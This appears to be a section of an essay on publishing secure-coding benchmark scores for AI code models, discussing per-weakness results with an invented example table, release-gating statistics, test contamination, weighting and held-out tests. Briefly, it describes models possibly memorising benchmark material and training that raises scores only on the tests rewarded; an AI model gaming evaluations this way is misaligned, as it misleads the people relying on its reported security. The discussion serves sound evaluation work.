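Even an accurate joint rate can mislead if a company publishes only the total. In an invented example, a benchmark has 20 tasks for each of five weaknesses, and the old and new models both write working code every time.

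| Weakness | Secure solutions, old model | Secure solutions, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Path traversal | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Log injection | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Weak cryptography | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Unsafe data loading | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All tasks | 52% | 62% |

The joint rate rises by 10 points and the gap shrinks from 48 points to 38. But 12 of the new model's 20 programs load data unsafely, up from 2, which can let an attacker run code on the server. A company whose software loads data from strangers would be worse off after the upgrade. Similarly, DeepSeek's newest models have a narrower gap than its first, but almost all their working solutions load data unsafely.

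Comparing each weakness with the previous version would catch the problem. Turning the comparison into a rule for blocking releases is harder, because some results will get worse by chance. CWEval covers 31 types of weakness. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is:

```
1 − 0.95^31 ≈ 0.80
```

A company that blocked every release with a "significant" regression would block four out of five releases that had no real regression. It would do better to retest the weakness in question with many new tasks, and hold the model back only if the bad result persists. CWEval has too few tasks for such a retest.

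A software team has an easier job because it judges particular code rather than a model's average behaviour. It can keep an attack test for every flaw it has fixed and block any merge that fails one. Santos de Moura and colleagues also advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they switch to a new model version.

### Whether a published score would stay honest

Once a score matters commercially, companies will train for it. They can do this legitimately, for example by teaching a model to remove line breaks from log messages, but the model may instead memorise the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material before. It therefore built a private version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public only between June and August 2026, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome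 browser.

The same approach would work for secure coding, with new tasks for each release. Before retiring the old model, the company would have to run it on the new tasks as well, or the two scores wouldn't be comparable. Santos de Moura and colleagues had to reuse earlier results for Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google no longer offers it.

Rewriting public tasks takes less work but is a less reliable way to prevent contamination. Patir and colleagues took their scenarios from three existing benchmarks and reworded them so thoroughly that the typical task shares only 0.7% of its five-word sequences with the original. They still list contamination as a limitation, because a model may recognise a problem even when it is reworded.

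A high score also gives little information about weaknesses that the benchmark leaves out. *SECCODEPLT* is much larger than CWEval, with more than 5,900 samples in 44 risk categories, checked by running the code. DualGauge has fewer tasks but covers more types of weakness, though it largely leaves out flaws specific to one language, such as memory errors in C++. No benchmark can include every weakness, so a release should list the ones tested and avoid calling a model "secure" without that list.

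Some weaknesses also do more harm than others. In the invented example, the number of insecure solutions falls from 48 to 38 with the new model. But if unsafe data loading counts five times as much as the other weaknesses, the weighted total rises from 56 to 86, which makes the new model worse. The right weights depend on the software, since the flaw doesn't matter in a program that never loads outside data. Publishing the results for each weakness lets customers apply their own weights, which is better than letting the company choose weights that suit its model.

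The hardest objection to answer is that publishing security scores may change nothing by itself. Veracode has tested over 150 models and has published its results on log injection since July 2025, but the pass rate has barely moved. Most AI companies didn't fix the flaw, even though the fix takes only one line of code.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that Veracode is an outside company and few customers choose a model by its ranking, whereas a security score in the developer's own release post, next to the functional score, would be harder to ignore. They may be right, but the benefit would then depend on customers asking for the score or on companies agreeing to block releases that score badly.

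### Using the same kind of test for training and checking

A trusted joint test would also help with the other two proposals. A company could use it as a reward in training. Le and colleagues got better training results from attacks on the running program than from a scanner. In a pipeline, good attack tests could replace some of the tests that a language model writes for itself, which are sometimes wrong. A team's own tasks will differ from those in the benchmark, but the team can copy the benchmark's method of stating an outcome that an attack must never achieve.

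If a company rewards a model for passing certain security tests, a high score on them afterwards shows only that the training worked for those tests. The company would need to hold back other tests, preferably covering whole types of weakness. For example, it might train on 40 types and report results for 20 others. If the model's score on those 20 improved, that would suggest it had learned more than how to fix the specific weaknesses it was trained on.
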